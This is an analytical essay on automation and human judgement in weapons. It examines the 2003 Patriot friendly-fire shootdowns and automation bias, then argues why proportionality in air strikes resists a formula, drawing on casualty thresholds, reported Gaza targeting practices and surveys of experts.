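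Patriot's software classifies each track as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, relying heavily on how the object flies, including its speed, altitude and path. To determine whose it is, Patriot also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists location, speed, IFF and electronic emissions among the inputs. The possible identities in the 1987 manual are friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile.

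These two judgements overlap because both use IFF replies. Missiles do not answer IFF queries, so Patriot treats the lack of a reply as one sign that a track is a missile. An aircraft with a dead transponder therefore loses its best proof of being friendly and also looks more like a missile.

Operators can leave identification to the software or do it themselves, and they separately choose between two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software finds and ranks threats, but nothing launches until an operator approves. In automatic mode, Patriot launches at threats that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

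*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, a computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto. Patriot's semi-automatic mode roughly matches level five, and its automatic mode roughly matches level six. If a distracted operator does nothing, the system can launch in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

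### A design for heavy missile attack

John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, once asked an engineer at the main contractor where Patriot's automatic mode came from. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the engineer traced it to Safeguard, a 1970s US system for intercepting nuclear warheads. Once someone authorized it to start, Safeguard mostly ran the battle by itself. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a weapon meant to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where few objects would be friendly and any delay could be disastrous.

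Patriot works much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use. Its first tactical guidance, in 1984, ruled out using the automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War Patriot had to intercept Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which is too fast and complex to do by hand. Crews switched to automatic, and the Army came out of the war confident in it, despite anecdotes about near misses with friendly aircraft. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002 official guidance described automatic engagement as the default.

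Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode is close to all or nothing. Operators can switch it on and off, but they have few ways to influence its logic while it runs. An Aegis captain can write a doctrine statement that restricts firing to low, fast, inbound tracks. A Patriot crew in 2003 was less able to adapt the weapon to the day's conditions, and the crew that shot down the Tornado was using criteria written for use worldwide.

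### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the Patriot strike on an RAF Tornado. Just before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, two Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. After the second began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The Patriot system queried the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew fired, and the missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet.

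Both countries found that the crew had correctly applied the self-defence ROE for anti-radiation missiles. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense". A missile diving at your position is about as clear a hostile act as ROE can describe, but the crew could see only a symbol, and in practice the rule allowed them to fire on that basis.

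That symbol was wrong partly because the programmed criteria covered the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. Suppose one such missile flies level at 500 knots and another dives at 1,500. Criteria broad enough to cover both would also cover many jets coming in to land. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and matched to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

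The Tornado's lack of an IFF response was also misleading. Its IFF had passed a ground check before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use them only if they knew theirs had failed.

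The Patriot crew had few ways to check whether the aircraft was friendly. The Tornado did not answer Mode 4, the encrypted IFF query, and the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that coalition aircraft in Iraq also used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributing factor, though they would have made no difference if the power failure disabled the whole transponder. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to contact battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which, unlike theirs, had a data link and a wider view of the airspace.

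In the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) concludes that the battery depended on a single means of identification, which failed. McCarthy argues that a safe design would have given the crew another way to identify an aircraft whose IFF was not working, whatever the reason. The thesis takes its facts from the official inquiries, so it is not independent evidence of the events.

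The crew could also have waited, and the Ministry of Defence thought that Patriot would probably then have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. How realistic waiting was depends on how long the crew had to decide, and the sources disagree. The British summary gives about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for designing equipment around its users, gives less than ten seconds, which would not have been enough for a radio call to the neighbouring battery, though a minute might have been. The British figure is probably better, because the inquiry was specifically about this event and had witness statements from both countries.

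Waiting is dangerous if the missile is real. The 1987 Army manual describes decoys placed 400 to 600 metres from the radar to draw anti-radiation missiles away, so Patriot's designers had considered defences other than firing. The British summary does not mention whether this battery had decoys.

The inquiry criticised the ROE as not robust enough to stop a crew from misidentifying a friendly aircraft and shooting it in self-defence, but it did not propose better wording. The ROE could have required confirmation from a second, independent source before a crew fired on a suspected anti-radiation missile near a friendly air base. That would have saved the Tornado, but because this battery had no data link, it would also have left the crew unable to shoot at a genuine missile.

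### The F-16 that fired on a battery

In its only sentence on the next incident, the Defense Science Board says a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". In April 2003 CBS News called the later F/A-18 shootdown the third known time in the war that a Patriot had failed to tell friend from enemy. That count seems to include this incident, in which the aircraft was an F-16. If so, the battery had probably treated the F-16 as a target before the pilot fired.

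Whatever the exact sequence, the pilot mistook a friendly radar for a hostile one. He was presumably applying a self-defence rule or a permission to attack enemy air defence radars. Radar type is measurable, but it can't distinguish an enemy radar from a friendly one pointed at the aircraft by mistake. It would have been useful to check a current list of friendly battery positions or call whoever controlled the airspace. A battery can query an aircraft by IFF, but the pilot had no equivalent way to query the battery.

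This case shows that a trained person making the decision can still misidentify a target. The one-sentence account is too brief to show whether the pilot had time to do better.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode and, according to Hawley, had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the software could keep selecting targets but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

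On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when two Patriot batteries told their command post that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the software needed only a ready launcher to fire. The system fired and killed White.

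The rule was to engage ballistic missiles that threatened a defended area, with standby as an extra human check. The check failed because the effect of the order depended on a setting that the director either did not know about or forgot under pressure. Whoever added this check to the automated process had not made sure that the director would know when they were making the decision.

Accounts of the false input differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* noted that Central Command's published summary did not explain why. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had travelled with a Patriot battery during the war, also found evidence that Patriot radars were misreading friendly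 aircraft. Hawley (2007) also described the case as one of a misclassified aircraft.

In his 2017 account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference with the radar caused Patriot to report a missile where there was none. The newest Patriot interceptor, PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

If the later version is right, the F/A-18's transponder was irrelevant to the decision to fire, since a false track has no transponder. Reports of the same missile from two batteries would also be weaker confirmation than they seem, because interference could have affected both radars. Hawley had access to people and documents that reporters did not, but he doesn't explain why his account changed.

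An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley calls this hindsight. His objection is persuasive about the order itself, because the director did not know that he was starting an engagement. Whether he could have aborted it in time depends on what he saw in the seconds after launch.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

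During about 30 days of fighting, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the intercepts as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. The Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at about 4,000 to one.

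When friendly sorties outnumber missiles by that much, most of the targets Patriot labels as missiles can be friendly aircraft even if its error rate is very low. The table shows the results for different rates of mistaking a friendly sortie for a missile, assuming that Patriot correctly labels every real missile. The last column repeats the calculation for a much heavier attack of 900 missiles.

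| Friendly sorties mistaken for missiles | Mistakes in 41,000 sorties | Friendly share of all "missiles", 9 real ones | Friendly share, 900 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 98% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% | 0.2% |

If the software made one mistake in a thousand, a crew that fired at every missile symbol would be shooting at its own side more than 80% of the time. In the heavy attack, with the same error rate, the missile symbols would be right 96% of the time. Trusting the symbol and firing quickly is therefore sensible in the heavy attack but reckless in the first case. A commander with an intelligence briefing usually knows which kind of war the crew is fighting, but Patriot's radar cannot measure this.

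The bottom row corresponds to what happened. US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley gives the fratricide rate as 18%, which the Army general responsible for air defence training found unacceptable. Per sortie, the rate was about one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board points out that with some 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, so the failure rate per sighting was even lower.

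The 18% figure represents two of eleven engagements, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. It is the share of Patriot's engagements that hit friendly aircraft, not a pilot's chance of being shot down. If a false track caused the loss of the F/A-18, that error had nothing to do with the number of friendly sorties, although the crowded sky made the interceptor more likely to encounter an aircraft.

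The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles alone. The nine genuine targets were all ballistic missiles, so the only target that a US Patriot engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the war was the Tornado.

### Hawley's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked for help with a problem he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He wanted to know how operators could be vigilant at the right moment. Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

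They traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, without finding out whether people could do it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and tactics did not reflect this. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested the assumption. It put inexperienced people in important posts and drilled them in routines. The 2007 paper describes the prevailing culture as one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

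Hawley concludes from this that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The crew can intervene in principle, but they don't know enough to tell when they should, so the software's choice stands. US policy had required "positive human control" of such weapons for about twenty years. Hawley writes that nobody had clearly defined the term, and that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

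The argument draws on research into people who stop doing a task and start supervising a machine that does it. Hawley and colleagues group the resulting problems under loss of situational awareness and decay of skill. Someone who only watches understands events less well, notices faults later and takes longer to regain control. The skills needed to take over also fade from lack of use. Long periods in which nothing goes wrong make these problems worse, because they are tiring to watch and lead the operator to believe that checking is unnecessary.

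Automation bias was another problem. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction, and they classify the Patriot cases as errors of commission. They also report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. The British account of the Tornado shootdown fits that description, since the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and then launched. If a person did confirm that engagement, requiring human approval did not prevent the shootdown.

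There is good evidence that the Army trained its crews to trust Patriot too much, since its own board and the British inquiry both reached that view. It is less clear that excessive trust caused each death. Automation bias means trusting a system despite contrary evidence, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had hardly any. Their screen showed a missile symbol and no IFF reply, with no wider picture for comparison. Better training might have given them a reason to doubt the symbol, such as how unlikely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was, but it would not have given them the missing data. In the F/A-18 case, the director had lost track of what mode the batteries were in, which is a failure of situational awareness.

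Hawley also has a personal stake, which he discloses. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning the Army about relying on the automatic mode, and a warrant officer who had helped investigate the shootdowns later told him that he had predicted everything. His early warning gives his account some credibility, but it may also incline him to blame training and supervision for problems that had other causes.

His later view is more pessimistic than the slogan about untrained crews. By 2017 he was no longer sure what adequate training for the job would be, and he called it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still does not want to abolish the automatic mode, because operators who insisted on checking everything would fall behind in a mass ballistic missile attack, and he considers too little trust an error too.

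### The case for repairing the equipment

The inquiries also support a more optimistic reading, that crews made reasonable decisions from bad information and need better information. The Defense Science Board's first complaint was that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. It said that exercises had been revealing this for years, and that it was puzzled by the lack of any serious effort to fix the problem. Its second complaint was that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share and match their tracks, which left a battery "very much alone".

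This reading is convincing for the Tornado, because several measures could have helped prevent the shootdown without requiring exceptional judgement from the operator. A working transponder would have prevented it, and narrower missile criteria probably would have too. A data link would have made it less likely. Flight planners could also have routed aircraft away from the batteries or given them a protected corridor home.

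The Board itself did not think repairs were enough. Its third criticism was that Patriot's way of operating was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attack, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. The Board and Hawley therefore differ mostly in emphasis.

A test in 2006 came closest to comparing the two explanations. The Army had rewritten much of Patriot's software in response to the war, and Hawley's team watched a unit train for the test and take part in it. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent", which is evidence against the idea that one round of software fixes would solve the problem. But the test does not settle which explanation is right, because the crews had fallen short of their training goals and the equipment was still dropping tracks, mismatching them and losing network connections.

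Identification faults have also proved hard to eliminate. The *Gettysburg* had trouble with Mode 5, the successor to Mode 4, eighteen years after that test. Repairs are worth making, but a force that writes its firing rules on the assumption that IFF works will eventually apply them when IFF has failed.

### Changes after the shootdowns

The fastest change came after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically authorised the shot. This made another accident like the Tornado shootdown much less likely. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so the restriction was never tested against an attack. Similar limits were still in force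 in 2017.

Over time, the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong and added more oversight of firing decisions. Instructors began using scenarios like those of 2003 and teaching operators to question a track's classification. But the length of training hardly changed, and operators still moved on to other jobs before they became really proficient.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft carry out an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. Both measures require few resources and address a dangerous feature of the accident, that nobody knew the transponder was not working.

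### How the Army and the Navy ran similar systems

Aegis and Patriot offer similar settings, from manual to automatic fire. Kahn and colleagues compare them to show how much depends on the organisation using them. They describe the Army's practice with Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's practice with Aegis as biased towards the human.

| | Army, Patriot in 2003 | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
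| Usual setting | Automatic engagement as the default | Preference for decisions by the crew |
| Control over automation | Mainly a choice of mode | Separate doctrine statements that a crew can switch on one by one |
| People identifying tracks | Two operators in a battery's cabin, with support from battalion if links work | Several qualified sailors, who can also do it by hand |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system and react quickly | Expect parts of it to fail |

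The Navy was already sceptical in 1991, when it warned sailors in a training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning and told them to get aircraft to look at a contact that does not reply. But when time is short, the manual continues, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Under pressure, even the more sceptical service used the same assumption that Patriot's software applied to the Tornado.

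Some of the contrast comes from the equipment and the job. A cruiser has room for a large combat team, while a Patriot battery has to fit its operators into a truck. Patriot's main task in 2003, stopping ballistic missiles, also leaves much less time than most Aegis tasks. Kahn and colleagues rely heavily on manuals and official guidance, which are better evidence of what a service wants its crews to do than of what they actually do.

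The Army nevertheless came to see the staffing difference as important. For the 2006 test, it added a fire coordination centre to the battalion command post, modelled loosely on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, and considered making the centre's staff responsible for firing decisions. Hawley quotes the reasoning behind the change, which was that having two people in a van run engagements was "no longer viable". The staff would first have to show that they could improve decisions without taking too long.

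A larger team and a sceptical culture do not always prevent mistakes either, as the *Vincennes* had already shown. The Navy's preference for human decisions may also not be stable, since its investigators found an over-reliance on technology on the *Gettysburg* similar to what the Army's board had described in Patriot crews twenty years before.

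## Why the proportionality of an air strike resists a formula

The Aegis and Patriot crews were trying to identify an object. Before an air strike, a staff may know exactly what the target is, and that it is lawful, and still not know whether they may attack it, because civilians live next door. The question is one of proportionality, which compares the expected harm to civilians with the expected military advantage. Nobody has agreed how to measure military advantage, or how much of it justifies a given amount of civilian harm, so the comparison is less suited to a computer than it looks.

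### The legal test

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits attacks when the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage, separately or together, would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. According to *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), Article 57 makes the people who plan or decide on attacks responsible for following this rule, including by calling off an attack. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but both accept the rule as binding customary law.

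The treaty prohibits "excessive" harm and does not contain the word "proportionality." An attack whose harm is not excessive can still be unlawful. If a smaller bomb would destroy the target and kill fewer people, the duty of precaution requires using it, however valuable the target.

The best-known test for judging a commander comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him in 2003. According to the ICTY's digest of the case, the test is whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of what the attacker could know, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators may therefore consider only what was knowable at the time, so a commander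 who expected fifty deaths is not cleared if the building turns out to have been empty.

The Galić standard specifies whose viewpoint counts but not how much harm is too much, and courts have mostly dealt with easy cases. The judges in Galić considered the shelling of a football match attended by about 200 people, many of them children, and thought it would have been disproportionate even if the gunners had been aiming at the soldiers in the crowd. In a 2006 ruling on the targeted killing of suspected terrorists, Israel's Supreme Court said that shooting a sniper on his porch, at some risk to a neighbour, would be proportionate, but bombing the building and harming scores of residents would not. The court said that the hard cases lie between these two examples.

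The same tribunal once used a numerical standard for a related question. When its judges tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina for shelling towns in 1995, they presumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a military target had been aimed at it. In 2012 the appeal judges rejected the standard because the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at 200 metres.

### A launcher beside a block of flats

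In a hypothetical strike, the target is an enemy rocket launcher mounted on a truck in the courtyard of a block of flats. It has been firing on a bridge that a brigade is due to cross tonight. The staff has confirmed the target and picked the smallest bomb that will destroy it.

The number of civilian deaths depends mostly on whether the nearest wall holds. The staff estimates a 60% chance of two deaths, a 30% chance of six, and a 10% chance of twenty, which would happen if a corner of the building collapsed. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 5. The staff also thinks that destroying the launcher would save about ten soldiers at the bridge.

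The obvious formula is to attack if

H ≤ λ × A

where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the military advantage, and λ (lambda) is the amount of civilian harm that one unit of advantage can justify. With H at 5 and A at 10, the attack is lawful if λ is at least 0.5 and unlawful if it is lower.

One officer sets λ at 1, reasoning that a soldier's life is worth as much as a civilian's. This allows up to ten civilian deaths, so the strike goes ahead. A colleague sets it at 0.25, reasoning that soldiers carry arms and have accepted risks that the families in the flats have not. This lowers the limit to 2.5 deaths, so the strike is called off. Both reasons are respectable, and the Protocol provides no basis for choosing between them.

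They might also disagree about H. The Protocol refers to harm that "may be expected", which could mean the likeliest outcome, the average, or a bad case that a prudent person would plan for.

| Figure used for civilian deaths | λ = 0.25 (limit 2.5) | λ = 1 (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest outcome, 2 | Attack | Attack |
| Average, 5 | Do not attack | Attack |
| Bad case, 20 | Do not attack | Do not attack |

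H has to include injuries and damage as well as deaths, because the rule covers all three. If the blast would wreck the pump that supplies the district's water, somebody has to decide how losing the pump compares with losing a life before λ can be applied.

Choosing a unit for A is harder. Measuring it in soldiers' lives makes the arithmetic easy, but some lawyers dispute how far an attacker may count its own troops' safety as military advantage. The staff could instead use the share of the enemy's launchers destroyed (one of forty, or 2.5%) or the increase in the brigade's chance of getting across (from 70% to 85%). Each measure needs its own λ, and no rate exists for converting one into another. Several states, including Britain, also declared on joining the Protocol that they understand advantage to mean the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of isolated parts of it. A strike on one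 launcher might matter mainly because it draws attention away from a landing fifty miles off, which the staff could not learn by examining the launcher alone.

Advantage can also change after the aircraft releases the weapon. Suppose the bomb glides for several minutes, and two minutes after release the brigade commander postpones the crossing for three days because the river has risen. The launcher now has no worthwhile target tonight, and aircraft may be able to hit it later on an open road. The staff lowers its figure for the advantage from ten to two. Even the officer who set λ at 1 would now allow only two deaths, but the strike is still expected to cause five. Once someone realises this, Article 57 requires them to call off the attack if they can.

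Nothing in the courtyard has changed, so a camera in the nose of the bomb shows the same truck and flats. A data link could send the weapon a new value for A, and its software could redo the comparison in a millisecond, but only after somebody notices that a decision about the river affects the strike. The people making that decision may not know that the bomb is in the air.

### What militaries do calculate

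Militaries put numbers on the civilian side of the comparison. Before a strike, staff produce a collateral damage estimate, a calculation of the civilian harm the strike is expected to cause. The US method, set out in a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, has five levels, and the analyst works up through them and stops once the risk looks low.

| Level | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms the target and looks for civilian objects within a generous danger radius |
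| 2 | Narrows the radius for a broad class of weapon |
| 3 | Narrows it again for a particular warhead and fuze |
| 4 | Considers how the nearby buildings are built and how the weapon will arrive |
| 5 | Estimates how many people the strike would kill or injure |

At level 5 the analyst uses tables of how many people usually occupy a type of building at a given hour. If the bomb would damage 2,500 square feet of flats, and the table gives two people per 1,000 square feet at midday and six at night, the estimate is five people at midday and fifteen at night. Software already does much of this work, and one American program became known as "Bugsplat". In principle, investigators can check the estimates afterwards by counting the dead.

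The estimates have known gaps. They generally leave out secondary explosions, which may be the main danger when the target is a truck full of rockets beside a block of flats. They also leave out slower effects, such as disease after the water supply fails. A table of typical occupancy does not include relatives who moved in last week because their own street was being bombed.

Some forces then compare the estimate with a casualty threshold. The United States called its threshold the "non-combatant cut-off value". If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than this number, the commander had to ask a superior for approval. The value was reportedly thirty for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the later campaign against Islamic State, it varied with the kind of target and how built-up the area was, and was sometimes zero. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine.

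A threshold like this determines who has to make the decision but not what the decision should be, because it has a figure for H and none for A. A strike under the limit can be unlawful if the target hardly matters, as with the parked truck in the earlier example. If the launcher were about to fire nerve gas at a city, a strike expected to kill forty people would go to a higher commander, who might well find it lawful. Under the American method, the commander still has to judge separately, once the estimate is done, whether the harm would be excessive.

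An officer who has approved a hundred strikes under a limit of ten expected civilian casualties may start to treat any strike below the limit as acceptable, without weighing the harm against the military advantage. Software that uses the limit as its permission to fire would omit that weighing from every strike.

### The reported thresholds in Gaza

The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), a campaign group, calls Israel's use of military AI in Gaza "arguably the most controversial and extensively documented instance to date". These decision-support systems suggest targets, and people approve the strikes. The case is therefore evidence about human judgement when suggestions and numbers come quickly, not about weapons that select their own targets.

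In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers, who said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant marked by the Lavender system. For a few senior commanders, it allowed more than 100. The officers said that the twenty-second check before approving Lavender's targets, mentioned earlier, was mainly to make sure the target was a man. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

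The Israeli military disputes much of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must verify every target independently. It also says it assesses proportionality separately for each strike and does not attack when it expects excessive harm. But it acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October. The figures come largely from unnamed officers, though two news organisations arrived at similar ones.

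If the military is right, the numbers determined who could approve a strike, and a person still weighed each strike. By the officers' account, the number replaced that judgment. In effect, the same λ then applied to every junior militant, whether he was firing rockets that afternoon or had been at home for a month, and twenty seconds is not long enough to find out which.

The officers' account also shows how a reasonable-looking estimate can go wrong. They said that if the army thought half of a neighbourhood's residents had left, the software would count a house that normally held ten people as holding five. But families tend to leave together. If half of the houses are empty and the rest are full, the average is five people per house, but no house actually holds five. Under a limit of seven, the software would approve strikes on all of them, and half of those strikes would hit a house with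 ten people inside.

Mistaken identity is an even more serious problem for a fixed allowance of civilian deaths per militant, because the allowance makes sense only if the target is a militant. The same officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. When the man in the house is not a militant, the strike has no military advantage, and no number of civilian deaths is acceptable.

### What officers and experts answer when asked for a number

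People who know the law and the job do not seem to share even an unwritten λ. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Unreliable Protection*.

Researchers questioned 289 academics from eleven countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. Those who thought the target legitimate then chose one of four answers. They could allow the attack only if it put no civilian life at risk, allow it with almost any number of civilian deaths, give a maximum number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer.

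The specialists and officers understood the principle. They were less likely than the public to pick either extreme and, unlike the public, they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase. They agreed that the formula's limit should rise with A.

The academics and officers in the study did not agree on how high the limit on deaths should be. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019), which summarises the study, reports that the academics' median limit for a strike on the headquarters was 125 deaths and the officers' was 50. The 25th and 75th percentiles were 450 deaths apart for the academics and 183 apart for the officers. Even the academics' 40th and 60th percentiles, which are close to the middle of the group, were 100 deaths apart.

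By those figures, if the staff expected a strike on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, at least half of the officers who gave a number would forbid it, because their limit was 50 or lower. At least a quarter would allow it, because the 75th percentile cannot be below 183. So whether the strike went ahead could depend on which officer was on duty. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, described the missing number in the Israel Democracy Institute's article *Study Reveals* as a coefficient to multiply by military value. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he said, adding that the researchers had hoped the experts would help them find it.

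The study also tested whether irrelevant factors, such as the order of the two targets or an unrelated number shown beforehand, influenced judgments. These factors swayed the academics as easily as the public. The officers showed no significant bias, but with 234 of them, the study could have missed a moderate effect. A casualty threshold is also a number that people see before they judge, so the experiment gives some reason to fear that a threshold would pull lawyers' judgments towards it, and less reason to fear this for officers.

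The spread probably overstates how much officers would disagree in a real operation. They had no map, no intelligence, no legal adviser and nobody to argue with. "Main headquarters" is also vague, so two officers with the same λ could give different limits because they imagined headquarters of different importance. Officers asked for a number with no preparation are also prone to wild guesses. A yes-or-no question about one detailed strike might have produced more agreement.

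More detail would not remove all the disagreement, though. Critics of a different survey complained that it left out the context a commander would have. Its author replied at Just Security that even after considering every contextual factor, someone still has to weigh the lives against the military gain.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with new groups of officers or lawyers, but related studies suggest that part of the disagreement comes from people's values. In *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016), Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about targeted killings. The experts responded to the facts, as they should, and hawks and doves did so in much the same way. But hawks judged the plans proportionate about 91% of the time and doves about 52%, as if each camp had started from a different λ.

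Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler found a similar divide among the general public in six studies in Israel and the United States (*Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments*). Most of these studies again used a strike on a headquarters, and right-leaning participants accepted more deaths than left-leaning ones even when both countries were fictional, according to Petrova's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026). The researchers also asked participants how many deaths were unavoidable, to separate beliefs about the facts from moral judgement. Participants who were told that their own political side thought otherwise changed their view of what their side believed, but not their own answer.

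One experimental result is a reason to prefer machines. *What I don’t know can hurt you* (2024) reports five experiments in which 2,204 participants decided whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous target when doing so would kill a bystander. More than twice as many approved when they did not know who the bystander was as when they knew it was an innocent civilian. Additional Protocol I requires the opposite approach, because it says that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A programmer can make software count every unidentified person as a civilian, and the software will apply that rule as consistently at the end of a shift as at the start.

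### The argument against a formula, and the replies

The argument against a formula has three premises: civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, their weight depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance, and the law gives people the duty of weighing them. If all three are true, a formula cannot determine whether a strike is proportionate. Each premise has some merit but is weaker than it first looks.

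#### No common unit

Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, points out that comparing civilian losses with military advantage presupposes something else to which both relate. A shopper can compare apples with train tickets because both have a price. Nobody has identified a similar common measure for civilian losses and military advantage.

People compare civilian deaths with military advantage even though the two have no common unit. A commander who accepts five civilian deaths to save ten soldiers, but would refuse eight, behaves as if λ lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Transport ministries do something similar when they decide how much to spend on crash barriers. But without a common unit, a programmer has no neutral source for λ and must use somebody's value. Designers of software checks on lethal force face this problem as soon as they try to include proportionality.

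The disagreement among experts is also an argument for a formula, and probably the best one. A family's protection may otherwise depend on which officer is on duty, or on how that officer votes, while a fixed λ would at least treat similar strikes alike. Outsiders could also debate its value before a war instead of trying to reconstruct it afterwards. But governments generally classify such numbers, so that debate might never happen, and if λ were set too high, the error would affect every strike.

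A formula for proportionality would also be hard to test. Engineers can test a Patriot's classifier by showing it aircraft and counting the mistakes. Proportionality judgements have no such objective benchmark, as the Israel Democracy Institute notes. A developer could test whether software agrees with a panel of officers, but the officers would disagree with one another.

Others have drawn different lessons from the survey. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical follow-up, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character. A person's character seems hard to check before a strike. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute more usefully suggests concentrating on the process before the decision and the investigation after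 the attack. Much of a process can be written down, and software could block further steps until the staff has completed it.

#### Dependence on context

The postponed river crossing illustrates this premise. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) describes the work of Taylor Woodcock, who concludes that decision-support systems currently lack the capacity for the contextual, value-based judgements that proportionality requires. That finding was about the systems of 2023, and better software could take in more context. But it would still need access to the campaign plan, including the parts that exist only in a general's head.

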